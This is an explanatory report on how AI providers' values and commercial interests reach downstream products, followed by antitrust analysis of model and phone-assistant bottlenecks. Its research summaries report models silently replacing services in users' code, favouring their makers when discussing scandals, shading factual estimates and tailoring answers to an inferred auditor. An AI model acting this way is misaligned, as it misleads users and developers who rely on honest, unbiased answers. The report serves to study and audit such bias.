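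VIBench cannot show why a model made its choices. Google might have trained its model to favor Google Cloud, or the training data might have contained more Google examples for unrelated reasons. The benchmark also does not show that anyone paid more, got worse software or found it harder to switch. It covers only Python, and its prompts leave the choice of service open, whereas many developers have already chosen one.

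The definition of affiliation can also hide effects. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI and Microsoft as one provider because of their partnership. When they analyzed the two companies separately, GPT-5.4 favored OpenAI's services by 3.6 points in direct use and disfavored Microsoft's by 3.2. These opposite effects explain most of the model's apparent neutrality in the combined result.

### Popular services and favored services

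Models usually keep the service a developer has already chosen. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service in the code with another provider's without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. In a small human study, 87% of participants did not notice these swaps.

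On a smaller set of prompts that included many known swaps, instructing the models to keep the named service cut the swap rate by about 20 points on average. All seven models made more swaps with a general request for fair and objective answers than without one.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write new code and measured how unevenly they used different providers. Their measure, the Gini index, is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it nearly always uses the same one. The median was 0.80. But the study had no unaffiliated baseline. If a Google model and every control chose Google 90% of the time, the Gini index would be high and the vertical integration bias would be zero. Catal and colleagues calculated both measures for their affiliated models in direct use and found a correlation of −0.015, so concentration is almost no guide to whether a provider's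 model favors its owner, although it still matters to the companies left out.

Agents also choose among tools that do the same job, such as several weather services. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group. Bias was measured as the share of choices that would have to move for each tool to get an equal 20%. For example, a model that picks one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each has a bias of 0.40. The measured bias toward particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

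Most of the models selected the same tools even though the models came from different companies, which suggests that something other than a bias toward their owners' products explains the choices. How closely a tool's description matched the request was the best predictor of which tool a model selected, but it explained less than half of the variation.

One of their experiments does provide evidence about cause. Further training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on text full of references to a single tool raised its use of that tool from 0.6% to 12.8%. Exposure in training can thus create a preference without any instruction to favor the tool, although the model still chose this tool less often than it would have if it had used all the tools equally. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having a model list all the suitable tools and then picking one at random.

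### Do models protect their makers?

Code is only distantly related to values. How a model talks about the company that made it is a closer test, because the company's interest is clear and other companies' models can serve as controls.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, using 25 kinds of question. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance. Other models rated how favorable each answer was without being told which model had written it. The analysis adjusted for how negative each story was and how favorable each model's answers were in general, then tested whether models gave more favorable answers about their own makers.

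On a scale where 1 means complete partiality and 0 means none, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. All four results were statistically strong. There was no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Google's models showed no measurable leniency toward Google's scandals, but one of them had the largest bias toward Google's services in VIBench, so evidence of one kind of favoritism does not establish the other.

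Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, gave models questions that differed only in which AI company they named. In each question, a user who was thinking of investing in the company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

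In another test, a user weighing a job offer asked only for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user could not notice this pattern from a single answer.

OpenAI's models thus look slightly partial in one study and neutral in the other, but the studies used different models and tasks. Betley and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of their tests on Claude. Neither study shows whether any company intended the bias. Finke and Casper suggest it might also come from employees' writing in the training data, or from a goal the model developed by itself. They found that each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, which could mean that the problem is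 shrinking or that newer models more often recognize when they are being tested.

### Political and moral leanings

Models' political leanings sometimes vary with the developer or its country. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models on 24 issues and finds that DeepSeek consistently supports the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly oppose them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares models' descriptions of political figures in six languages and finds differences between regions and between American companies. But the same model gave different assessments in different languages, which suggests that the training text matters as well as the developer's decisions.

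The similarities among the best-known models are at least as striking. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tests eight models in 20 role-played scenarios and scores them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Other studies disagree about Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one that places it with the left-leaning majority and another that finds it the only right-leaning model of eight. If most providers' models lean the same way, a startup that switches between them will change its product's leaning little, and that leaning can't be attributed to any single provider.

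A model's moral preferences can also affect its factual answers. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 and an expected 50% for an unbiased model. GPT-5.6's lower figure might only reflect a weaker preference about where the donation goes.

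### What prompts and fine-tuning can remove

The system prompt is a startup's cheapest tool for removing such leanings, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored whether the tone was equally fair to both and whether the answers were helpful. Anthropic's published system prompt for even-handedness made Claude's tone more balanced but its answers less helpful by about as much. The combined score therefore barely moved, although a developer who measured only tone would have judged the prompt a success.

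Prompts worked better in some of Betley and colleagues' tests. The system prompt from Anthropic's Claude app often greatly reduced the bias in the donation task. In another task, coding agents graded answers labeled with the names of different models and favored some names over others. An instruction to load only the information needed for a fair assessment removed this bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it in both. As with the provider lists in VIBench, withholding the information worked better than asking the model to be fair.

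A product's branding might also matter. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that were told they were Kingo, a fictional model, came to prefer its fictional maker. If the health startup gives its assistant a new name and maker, some loyalty to the real provider might disappear. That would need testing in the app itself.

Fine-tuning can do more. Phan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, with rewards for both balance and helpfulness. Its combined score rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, while the best of the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 67.5%. They used one company's model to guide the training and another's to score the result, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that the training grader scores highly. The topics were mostly American, however. Also, a startup that rents a closed model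 can fine-tune it only if the provider allows it.

Fine-tuning can also change values by accident. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to like teams from particular American regions changed their political answers on many questions, but in no clear partisan direction. *Value Drifts* (2025), which follows small Llama and Qwen models through training, reports that training on ordinary instruction-following examples largely set the models' stances, and later training on people's preferences changed them little. A developer that fine-tunes for tone may therefore replace some of the provider's values without meaning to.

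A model that gives neutral answers may still have an underlying political leaning. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it a polite assistant. The internal structure that distinguishes the parties was still there after training, but it no longer drove the answers. Tam suggests that such neutrality may be fragile, which is a reason to test again after fine-tuning. However, a study of one small model cannot show how often the leaning returns.

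These results show only that some of a provider's values survive simple instructions and that a developer with enough access can change many of them. None of the experiments tracks one provider's values across a range of commercial products and compares those products with versions running on another model. Without that comparison, nobody can give a general figure for how much of a provider's values carries over into final products.

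### Effects on users' views

A provider's leaning might reach the product without changing what users think. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people, most of whom already had a view on the topic. Of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed. Because discussion alone changed some minds, the 28-point difference from the balanced chatbot is a better measure of the effect of disagreement than the full 59%. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not significant.

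Larger effects on what people write may not require persuasion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned those views into paragraphs. The participants could edit the paragraphs until they matched their opinions, but they made edits only 23% of the time, and most were minor.

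A model that rewrites a text may also change the position it expresses. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures how often a text seems to take the opposite position after a model rewrites it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 21% of texts against gun control appeared to favor it after rewriting, while fewer than 1% switched in the other direction. The rates varied with the topic and the model. A provider's model could therefore change the opinions people appear to express in public without changing what they think.

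*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok can all shift people's attitudes on policy, and that the ranking of GPT and Claude depends on the prompting strategy. These results show what the models can do, but give little evidence about which way an ordinary health or office app pushes its users. Long-term studies of such apps would be more informative than further short experiments.

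### An audit checklist

Tests of how much of a provider's behavior reaches the health app need a separate design from tests of the API's speed and reliability.

1. Write down the behavior, the expected direction and the size of effect that would matter before running any tests.
2. Choose tasks with a real choice. If only one service can do the job, picking it is no evidence of bias.
3. Use at least three unaffiliated models of similar ability, and report how the result changes when each is left out.
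4. Give every model the same prompts, tools and settings, and rotate the order of any options.
5. Test the bare model, then the model with the startup's system prompt and tools, then the finished app as patients use it.
6. Run the same app on another provider's model. This is the most direct test of what the provider contributes.
7. Include long conversations and agent tasks as well as single answers.
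8. Repeat each test, fix the model version where possible and record the date.
9. Hide the model's identity from whoever scores the answers, and have people check a sample.
10. Try the remedies a developer could afford, such as a clearer instruction or a shorter list of options, and measure again.

The fifth step is easy to skip. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, notes that most earlier work on product recommendations sent researchers' own questions through the API instead of the interfaces consumers see. Such tests can miss the effects of search tools, stored memories and the app's instructions.

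### Common errors

It is easy to mistake popularity for favoritism. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's model used Google in 98.6% of its answers about speech recognition, although DeepSeek has no stake in Google's success. Market share is a poor substitute for testing models from unaffiliated providers. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market, but its service appeared in only 2% of the models' code for cloud hosting.

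An assessor can also mistake the effect of list order for a preference for the agent's own provider. VIBench's agents chose their own provider 67% of the time when it was listed first, compared with 30% when it was listed last. An audit that always lists that provider first would find a large bias that would mostly disappear in a different order.

In political tests, a model may adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measures how far models' answers are from those of Democratic voters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the distance was 0.26 with no information about the user and 0.68 when the prompt suggested the user was conservative. An audit should therefore vary the apparent user as well as the question.

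Differences between models can also come from size or language. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera et al., 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found that larger models leaned further left and that the language of the questions changed the results. Comparing a provider's largest model with smaller control models could therefore make an effect of size look like company policy.

Finally, the model may change during the audit. Blankenstein and colleagues got unusually variable results from DeepSeek and traced them to a silent update between runs. They had to collect the data again because they had used an address that always served the latest version.

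## Deciding whether a provider is a bottleneck

A provider has little power over the startup as long as the startup can move to another model, even if most of the provider's choices survive in the health app. The provider's power grows as the alternatives get worse or switching gets slower. Courts have dealt with this problem since the railroad era, and an assessor can draw most of the necessary questions about AI from their cases.

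### Bridges, power lines and telephone networks

By the early 1900s, 24 railroads ran to St. Louis, but a group of them owned the railway bridges over the Mississippi, the main ferry and the terminals. Other railroads could not realistically build their own. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court let the owners keep the system but required them to admit other railroads on reasonable terms.

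*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) involved a company that looks more like an integrated AI provider. Otter Tail sold electricity to households and also owned the lines that carried power into their towns. When some towns decided to run their own local systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Court held that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of the lines to protect its retail business.

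In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court set out a four-part test for the essential facilities doctrine. MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach the people at each end. A plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the essential facility, that a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused to let the competitor use it, and that sharing it was feasible.

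The Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon was filling the rival's orders badly to keep customers for itself. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage companies from building networks and makes judges set prices and terms, which they do poorly. It said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. It added that the doctrine has no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. The four elements are still a good way to organize evidence, but a startup that relied on them in an American court today would probably lose.

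### The European tests

European law began with an equally strict test. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that company's business. The publisher could still sell its newspaper through shops, kiosks and the post, which was enough to defeat its claim even though these were less convenient. It would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for newspapers with a circulation as large as the rival's, not just for its own small one.

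The court relaxed this requirement in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel X wanted its app for finding and booking charging stations to work on Android Auto, and Google refused. The court ruled that when a dominant company has built a platform for other firms to use, and not only for its own business, access need not be indispensable. A refusal that harms competition can be abusive even if the app is viable without the platform, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security.

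The choice between the two tests may decide a case about AI. A model a provider rents to thousands of developers is plainly a platform for others. A microphone function that only the phone maker's assistant has used is harder to classify, because the maker can argue that it built the function for itself. The WhatsApp order on rival assistants applies this European case law to AI. Both tests cover only dominant companies, so a provider with several close rivals may fall outside them.

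### Competing for users while controlling access to them

A company can face strong competition for users and still be the only route to the users it has won. Mark Armstrong called this a "competitive bottleneck" in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006). It arises when each user is on only one platform, while the firms on the other side of the market need to be on every platform.

Suppose an assistant maker earns $10 a year from each user it can reach. A phone maker with a million users can charge it nearly $10 million a year for access, because those users carry no other phone. Competition between phone makers pushes each of them to spend this money on making phones cheaper to attract more users, but it doesn't reduce the charge. In Armstrong's model, the phone maker therefore sets the access terms that are best for itself and its users taken together, and ignores the interests of the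 assistant makers.

The result changes if people use several platforms at once, which economists call multi-homing. If half of those users also carried a rival's phone, the assistant maker could reach them there, and access to the first phone would be worth only about $5 million. Low profits and fierce price competition among phone makers are therefore poor evidence that access is open, and an assessor learns more from how many people carry two phones.

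### Five questions for an AI market

An assessor can draw five questions from the cases and Armstrong's theory, and should answer them separately for the model and the distribution channel.

1. Who needs access, and for what task? A model that summarizes emails well may be no substitute for one that checks drug interactions.
2. What else could they use, or build, before the lack of access ruins the business?
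3. How much would a switch cost, compared with the harm from staying on worse terms?
4. Do users on the other side rely on one supplier, or on several at once?
5. Has the owner refused or worsened access, and could it feasibly provide it?

Market share can't replace these questions. If a phone maker has 10% of users, every assistant maker must go through it to reach them, but most could stay in business without those users. A stage becomes a bottleneck for the whole market only when it is the only route to so many customers that rivals cannot compete without access to it.

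### Models: many suppliers and reluctant switchers

A provider's share depends on the kind of use. By Comscore's measure, OpenAI handled half of US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026. But *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports that Claude had 42% of the market for programmers' tools in 2025, while OpenAI had 21%.

It is more useful to ask whether customers see the models as substitutes. Korinek and Vipra used scores from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. The probability that model A beats model B is

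P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. In September 2024, the best models from first-placed OpenAI and fifth-placed Meta were 50 points apart, so people would have preferred OpenAI's answer 57% of the time. OpenAI's newest model was 130 points ahead of its own original GPT-4, which gives 68%. The gap between the five companies was thus smaller than the progress one company had made in 18 months. These scores are two years old and reflect general chat, so the health startup would need a similar comparison on medical questions.

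Prices have also fallen fast. Küsters and Kullas cite an estimate that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A monopolist whose costs collapse may cut prices too, so this alone doesn't prove competition. Korinek and Vipra offer better evidence. They report that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and a provider without close rivals would have had little reason to set prices that low.

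Open-weight models limit what a closed provider can impose, if they are good enough. Küsters and Kullas cite figures from early 2025 showing that the gap between open and closed models on some benchmarks shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still trail the closed leaders by some months. That delay hardly matters for a reminder app, but it might for a product that sells on having the strongest model available.

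But many developers don't take the cheaper option. Küsters and Kullas describe research by Nagle and Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and handles about 1% of the world's model use. Closed models received 80% of the usage there, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average and performed only modestly better. Some users chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue estimate that users gave up $24.8 billion in savings in 2025.

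Technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because changing models on OpenRouter takes very little work. Habit, brand and poor information are more plausible. Developers might also value reliability or legal assurances that benchmarks don't measure, in which case the estimate of lost savings is too high. Either way, these customers could leave, unlike the railroads at St. Louis. Because they tend to stay, a provider has some freedom to raise prices or tighten its rules, but probably not to make the product much worse.

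Other customers would find it harder to leave. A second study of OpenRouter, covering more than 100 trillion tokens, found that developers tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem, and their data systems and products gradually come to depend on it. Küsters and Kullas expect AI agents to deepen this dependence as firms build them into sales and other core work. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how long a large organization may need. Consumers usually pay a flat monthly fee, as Korinek and Vipra point out, which discourages them from subscribing to two assistants. Developers who pay by usage, however, can divide their requests among several providers at little extra cost.

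A provider can also be a bottleneck for a short time. Before GPT-4's public release in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley. Their competitors could not buy anything as good elsewhere. Other providers overtook the original GPT-4 within about 18 months. An assessor should therefore estimate how long a provider's lead will last and compare that with how quickly a company without access would lose its customers.

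On current evidence, no model provider is a bottleneck for most ordinary products, but an assessor may reach a different conclusion for a particular task. Being able to switch providers also does not guarantee a choice of behavior, since the good models may all refuse the same requests.

### Will the model market stay open?

Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition in 2024 but expected strong pressure toward concentration. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost, while serving another customer costs little, so a provider with more customers has a lower average cost per customer. If training costs grow faster than the market, fewer companies can cover them. For example, if the market yields $60 billion a year after running costs and each competitor must spend $10 billion on training, six equal companies can break even. If the market then doubles while training costs triple, only four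 can.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which a lab uses its best internal model to develop the next one faster than its rivals can. If that advantage grew with every generation, the leader might eventually leave everyone else behind. They suggest that the essential facilities doctrine could then apply to models that have become platforms, and that providers might have to serve all similar customers on equal terms, as electricity companies do.

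Schrepel and Pentland were more optimistic in *Competition between AI Foundation Models* (2023). They saw strong, dynamic competition and wanted legal institutions to help sustain it. Küsters and Kullas later moved toward this view. In March 2024 they had described a "winner-takes-most" market, but by January 2026 they found several leading companies with different strengths and considered their earlier concerns about models largely outdated.

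The two sides disagree mainly about the future, and events since 2024 have supported the optimists. But competition depends on investors who will fund expensive training while prices are low. Korinek and Vipra observe that xAI's rapid rise shows the market is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite sum", but almost no one can afford it. In 2024, three smaller labs (Inflection, Adept and Character.ai) lost key staff to Microsoft, Amazon and Google in deals that resembled takeovers. Küsters and Kullas warn that the cost of computing and energy could concentrate the market again, since Nvidia still dominates AI chips and three companies control 63% of cloud infrastructure.

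Assessors should therefore date any finding that models are replaceable. They could reopen it if fewer than three independent providers can do the task, if rivals need more than a year to match a new capability, or if prices rise after a competitor leaves.

*Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), an article published by George Washington University's Competition & Innovation Lab, argues that lock-in, foreclosure and a shift toward a single dominant firm are most likely downstream, where people use the models, particularly on phones.

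### Phones: defaults and permissions

Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, applies reasoning much like Armstrong's to phones. People generally carry one phone, and almost all phones in Europe run either Apple's or Google's operating system. A company that makes an AI assistant must therefore go through Apple to reach iPhone users and through Google to reach Android users.

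The most obvious counterexample is ChatGPT, which became the most widely used assistant in the United States even though OpenAI owns no phone operating system. People chose to install it or opened it in a browser. For an assistant that people open and type into, the company that controls the phone's operating system has evidently not been a decisive obstacle. Pre-installation may still help. The Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year, but Google's models also improved in that time, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from distribution.

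The objection is weaker for assistants that work across the whole phone. Such an assistant must respond when the user calls it, read what is on the screen or in other apps, carry out tasks in those apps, and use the phone's processor in the background. The operating system controls all of these functions. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of European mobile users have Android, where many of these functions were available almost exclusively to Gemini and not to assistants that users installed themselves.

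Scott Morton explains how these restrictions work. Holding down the home button opens Google's own tools and gives them the content of the screen. A low-power chip listens constantly for "Hey Google," but Google had closed that function to other companies. Only the phone's default assistant can use AppSearch, a system that searches data from many apps at once, and a phone can have only one default. A patient who wanted the startup's assistant to find a prescription this way would have to make it the default instead of Gemini, including for directions and text messages.

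In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 such functions to rivals under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets conduct rules for the largest platforms. Google objected that this would endanger users' security (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The DMA doesn't require the Commission to prove that the functions are indispensable or that Google abused its position. The order is therefore good evidence that rivals lacked access, but weaker evidence that they could not compete without it.

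Scott Morton fears that the market could quickly settle on one winner, because Google can learn from its users' interactions while rivals that cannot reach users fall behind. Korinek and Vipra are less worried about this. They note that user data is not the main source of improvement in models, and that a lagging company can catch up if each additional piece of data helps less than the last. But their evidence predates assistants that operate other apps, and records of successful and failed tasks may be more valuable than ordinary chats.

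A model provider can also become a channel to customers. In October 2025, OpenAI began letting companies such as Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow offer their services inside ChatGPT. Küsters and Kullas note that people cannot move their conversations, or the context built up in them, to another provider. If someone uses only ChatGPT and expects to book hotels there, a hotel service needs OpenAI's permission to reach that person, even though it could easily find another model for its own software.

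### Siri on Gemini

Apple owns one of the two main phone operating systems but buys much of the AI behind its assistant from Google, which owns the other. In a joint statement published by Google (2026) on January 12, the companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple released the rebuilt Siri to the public in September, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026).

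Apple and Google did not disclose the price of their deal. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Apple also tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic and, citing a single unnamed source, that the agreement is not exclusive. If these reports are right, Apple had a real choice of suppliers and may still have one.

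Payments for search suggest that access to users can be worth much more than access to a model. Scott Morton puts Google's payments to Apple, phone makers, browsers and carriers for default search placement at tens of billions of dollars a year. That is far more than Apple reportedly pays for one of the best models available, though the comparison is rough because Google's payments covered many partners and search earns a great deal from advertising.

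How much control Google has over Siri depends partly on where the model runs. The January statement said Apple's AI would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri used a custom Gemini model on Google Cloud servers, with smaller models on the phone. 9to5Mac, citing The Information, reports that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centers and the right to make smaller models from it. These accounts may describe different parts of the service. Google could in principle interrupt or slow the service if it runs the servers, but it would find it much harder to interfere with a copy in Apple's data centers.

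Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, stresses that Siri and Google's assistant are separate products. Apple can shape Siri's behavior with its own instructions and, if The Information is right, by retraining the models behind it. Some of Gemini's trained tendencies may survive these changes, in which case Google's training would shape the built-in assistants on both iPhones and Android phones. Joux (2026), in *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, considers the deal risky for Apple because it puts Gemini on every smartphone, although without Google's name on the iPhone. An assessor could test whether Gemini's tendencies survive in Siri by asking Siri, Gemini and several unrelated models the same questions.

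Apple kept control over access to its users. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the new Siri app opens with Siri but lets people switch to ChatGPT. *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that unpublished code in Apple's software would also let Claude appear as an extension. The code shows that Apple has prepared for other models, but it doesn't show that Apple has agreed to offer them. Apple would still decide which models appear and what they can do.

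Commentators disagree about who gained more from the deal. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) argues that the deal could give Google leverage over Apple. That depends on how long Apple would need to replace Gemini, which nobody outside the companies can judge well. Fortune (2026) suggests that the bigger gain for Google may be a foothold in Apple's distribution channel. But Apple says that Google cannot train on Siri users' data. If that is true, Google gets revenue from the deal but not the stream of user interactions that concerns Scott Morton.

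Scott Morton would decide whether to investigate Apple's partnership with Google based on how Apple complies with the DMA. If Apple opens the iPhone's functions to rival assistants, they can compete with Siri regardless of which model Siri uses. If it doesn't, Google will supply the model behind the favored assistant on both the iPhone and Android, and other providers will lose the only large phone channel that Google doesn't own.

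### Two weeks for the model, no substitute for the assistant

Suppose the health startup has 200,000 patients, of whom 120,000 use Android phones. It pays $30,000 a month for its model, and the provider raises the price by 25%, or $7,500 a month. The startup already has 2,000 medical questions with answers that its pharmacists have approved.

In the first week, two engineers connect the app to three other models and run all the questions through each. Two of the models do as well as the old one. In the second week, the pharmacists review every answer that differs, the engineers adjust the system prompt, and the startup moves 5% of patients to the better of the two before moving the rest. The work costs $20,000, which the startup recovers in less than three months by avoiding the price increase. The same two weeks of work would also let the startup avoid a new refusal rule, provided the other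 models don't have it.

Now the startup wants a patient holding a box of ibuprofen to be able to ask the phone aloud whether it is safe to take. On Android, the question goes to Gemini, which may also be able to find the patient's prescriptions in other apps. The startup's app is still in the app store, but it can't listen constantly for its own name, and it can't search those prescriptions unless it becomes the default assistant. Few patients would give up a general assistant for one that only discusses medicines.

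More engineering would not solve this problem. Paying $500 toward a different phone for each patient who uses Android would cost the startup $60 million, and the company that controls the new phone's software might reserve the same functions for its own assistant.

| Question | The model | The phone's assistant functions |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | Two models pass the medical tests | None on the same phone with equal permissions |
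| How long would a switch take? | Two weeks | Until patients change phones or the owner opens the functions |
| What would it cost? | $20,000 | $60 million, with no assurance of access |
| Can the startup use several at once? | Yes | Only by being on every phone system, as most patients carry one phone |
| Is it a bottleneck? | No | Yes for spoken help and help that draws on other apps; no for an app that patients open themselves |

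The final row depends on how patients ask their questions. If nearly all of them open the app and type, the assistant functions are only a convenience. The startup could check this by comparing how many medical questions reach its app from similar patients on phones with different default assistants.

The legal tests could also give different answers for the same phone. The startup would probably lose under *Bronner*, because the app store is a workable alternative, just as kiosks were for the newspaper. The Android Auto judgment would help the startup if it could show that Google is dominant, that Google built the relevant part of Android for other firms as well as itself, and that Google's refusal harms competition. An American court would start from *Trinko* and probably be skeptical of the startup's claim.

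The DMA order avoids these difficulties for Android in Europe. Google must open most of the functions by August 2027, and by August 2028 it must let several assistants listen for their own names at the same time. Phone makers may still preinstall assistants, choose the default one and charge for that position. Under the order, the startup's app could answer the spoken question about ibuprofen, but only for patients who had installed it and given it permission.

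## Testing whether a provider gains by favoring its own products

Google can stop the startup's app from answering spoken questions on Android phones, but it doesn't necessarily gain by doing so. A patient who gets good answers from the app has one more reason to keep an Android phone. Model providers face a similar choice with customers that compete with their own apps. A provider that drives such a customer away loses API sales, and it gains app sales only if some of the customer's users switch to its app.

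### The one-monopoly-profit argument

Chicago School economists argued that a company with a monopoly at one stage of supply usually can't earn a second monopoly profit by taking over the next stage. Suppose only one provider has a model good enough for medical questions, and patients will pay at most $20 a month for an app built on it. Each month, running the model costs $3 per patient, and the rest of the app costs $5. If the provider sells the app itself, it earns $20 − $3 − $5 = $12 per patient. If several startups sell equally good apps instead, the provider can charge them $15 per patient for the model. The startups sell at $20 and just cover their costs, while the provider still earns $15 − $3 = $12.

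Now suppose one startup's pharmacists make its app worth $24 to patients at no extra cost. The provider can charge that startup up to $19 and earn up to $16, so excluding it could cost the provider $4 per patient. A platform's owner profits when other firms make the products used with it better or cheaper, so it has a reason to give them access. Farrell and Weiser (2003) call this reasoning "internalizing complementary efficiencies" in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*.

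Vertical integration can also lower prices. When the provider and the app maker both have market power, each adds its own markup, which economists call double marginalization. Suppose 100 people would use an app if it were free, each extra dollar drives one of them away, and neither the model nor the app costs anything to run. A separate provider would charge the app maker $50 per user for the model, and the app maker would charge $75 and sell to 25 people. A single company would charge $50, sell to 50 people, and earn $2,500, compared with $1,875 for the two separate companies combined. Yoo (2021), in *Conways Law the Mirroring Hypothesis and the Importance of Technological Considerations*, counts the removal of the double markup among the efficiencies that made economists less suspicious of vertical combinations. An integrated provider's app may therefore undercut a startup's even if the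 provider has done nothing to exclude the startup.

### When exclusion pays

The provider earns the same $12 either way only if it can charge what it likes for the model and doesn't fear losing its monopoly. Farrell and Weiser set out several exceptions, including Baxter's law, named after William Baxter, the US official who oversaw the breakup of AT&T. If a regulator caps the model's price at $5, the provider earns only $2 per patient from the startups, but it could earn $12 from its own app by shutting them out. The DMA creates a similar incentive on Android, because Google must open the phone's functions to rival assistants free of charge. A regulator therefore has to check the quality of the access as well as whether it exists.

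Excluding competitors can also help a provider charge different customers different prices. Hospitals might pay $40 for a model that students would buy for $10. If the provider offers API access at $10 to reach students, an app maker could buy at that price and serve hospitals too. The provider avoids this by selling separate hospital and student apps and refusing to supply competing ones.

An app developer can also start competing with its provider's models. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which built its coding tool on other companies' models, released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July 2026. A provider that expects this from a customer may give up API revenue now to protect its model business later. Companies also misjudge their own interests and fail to agree on prices, so an assessor can't rule out exclusion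 just because the provider would lose money from it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit by selling its rivals worse or more expensive inputs, without cutting them off entirely. The rivals then have to raise their prices or offer a worse product, so the company can charge more for its own product or take some of their customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the company to lose money first.

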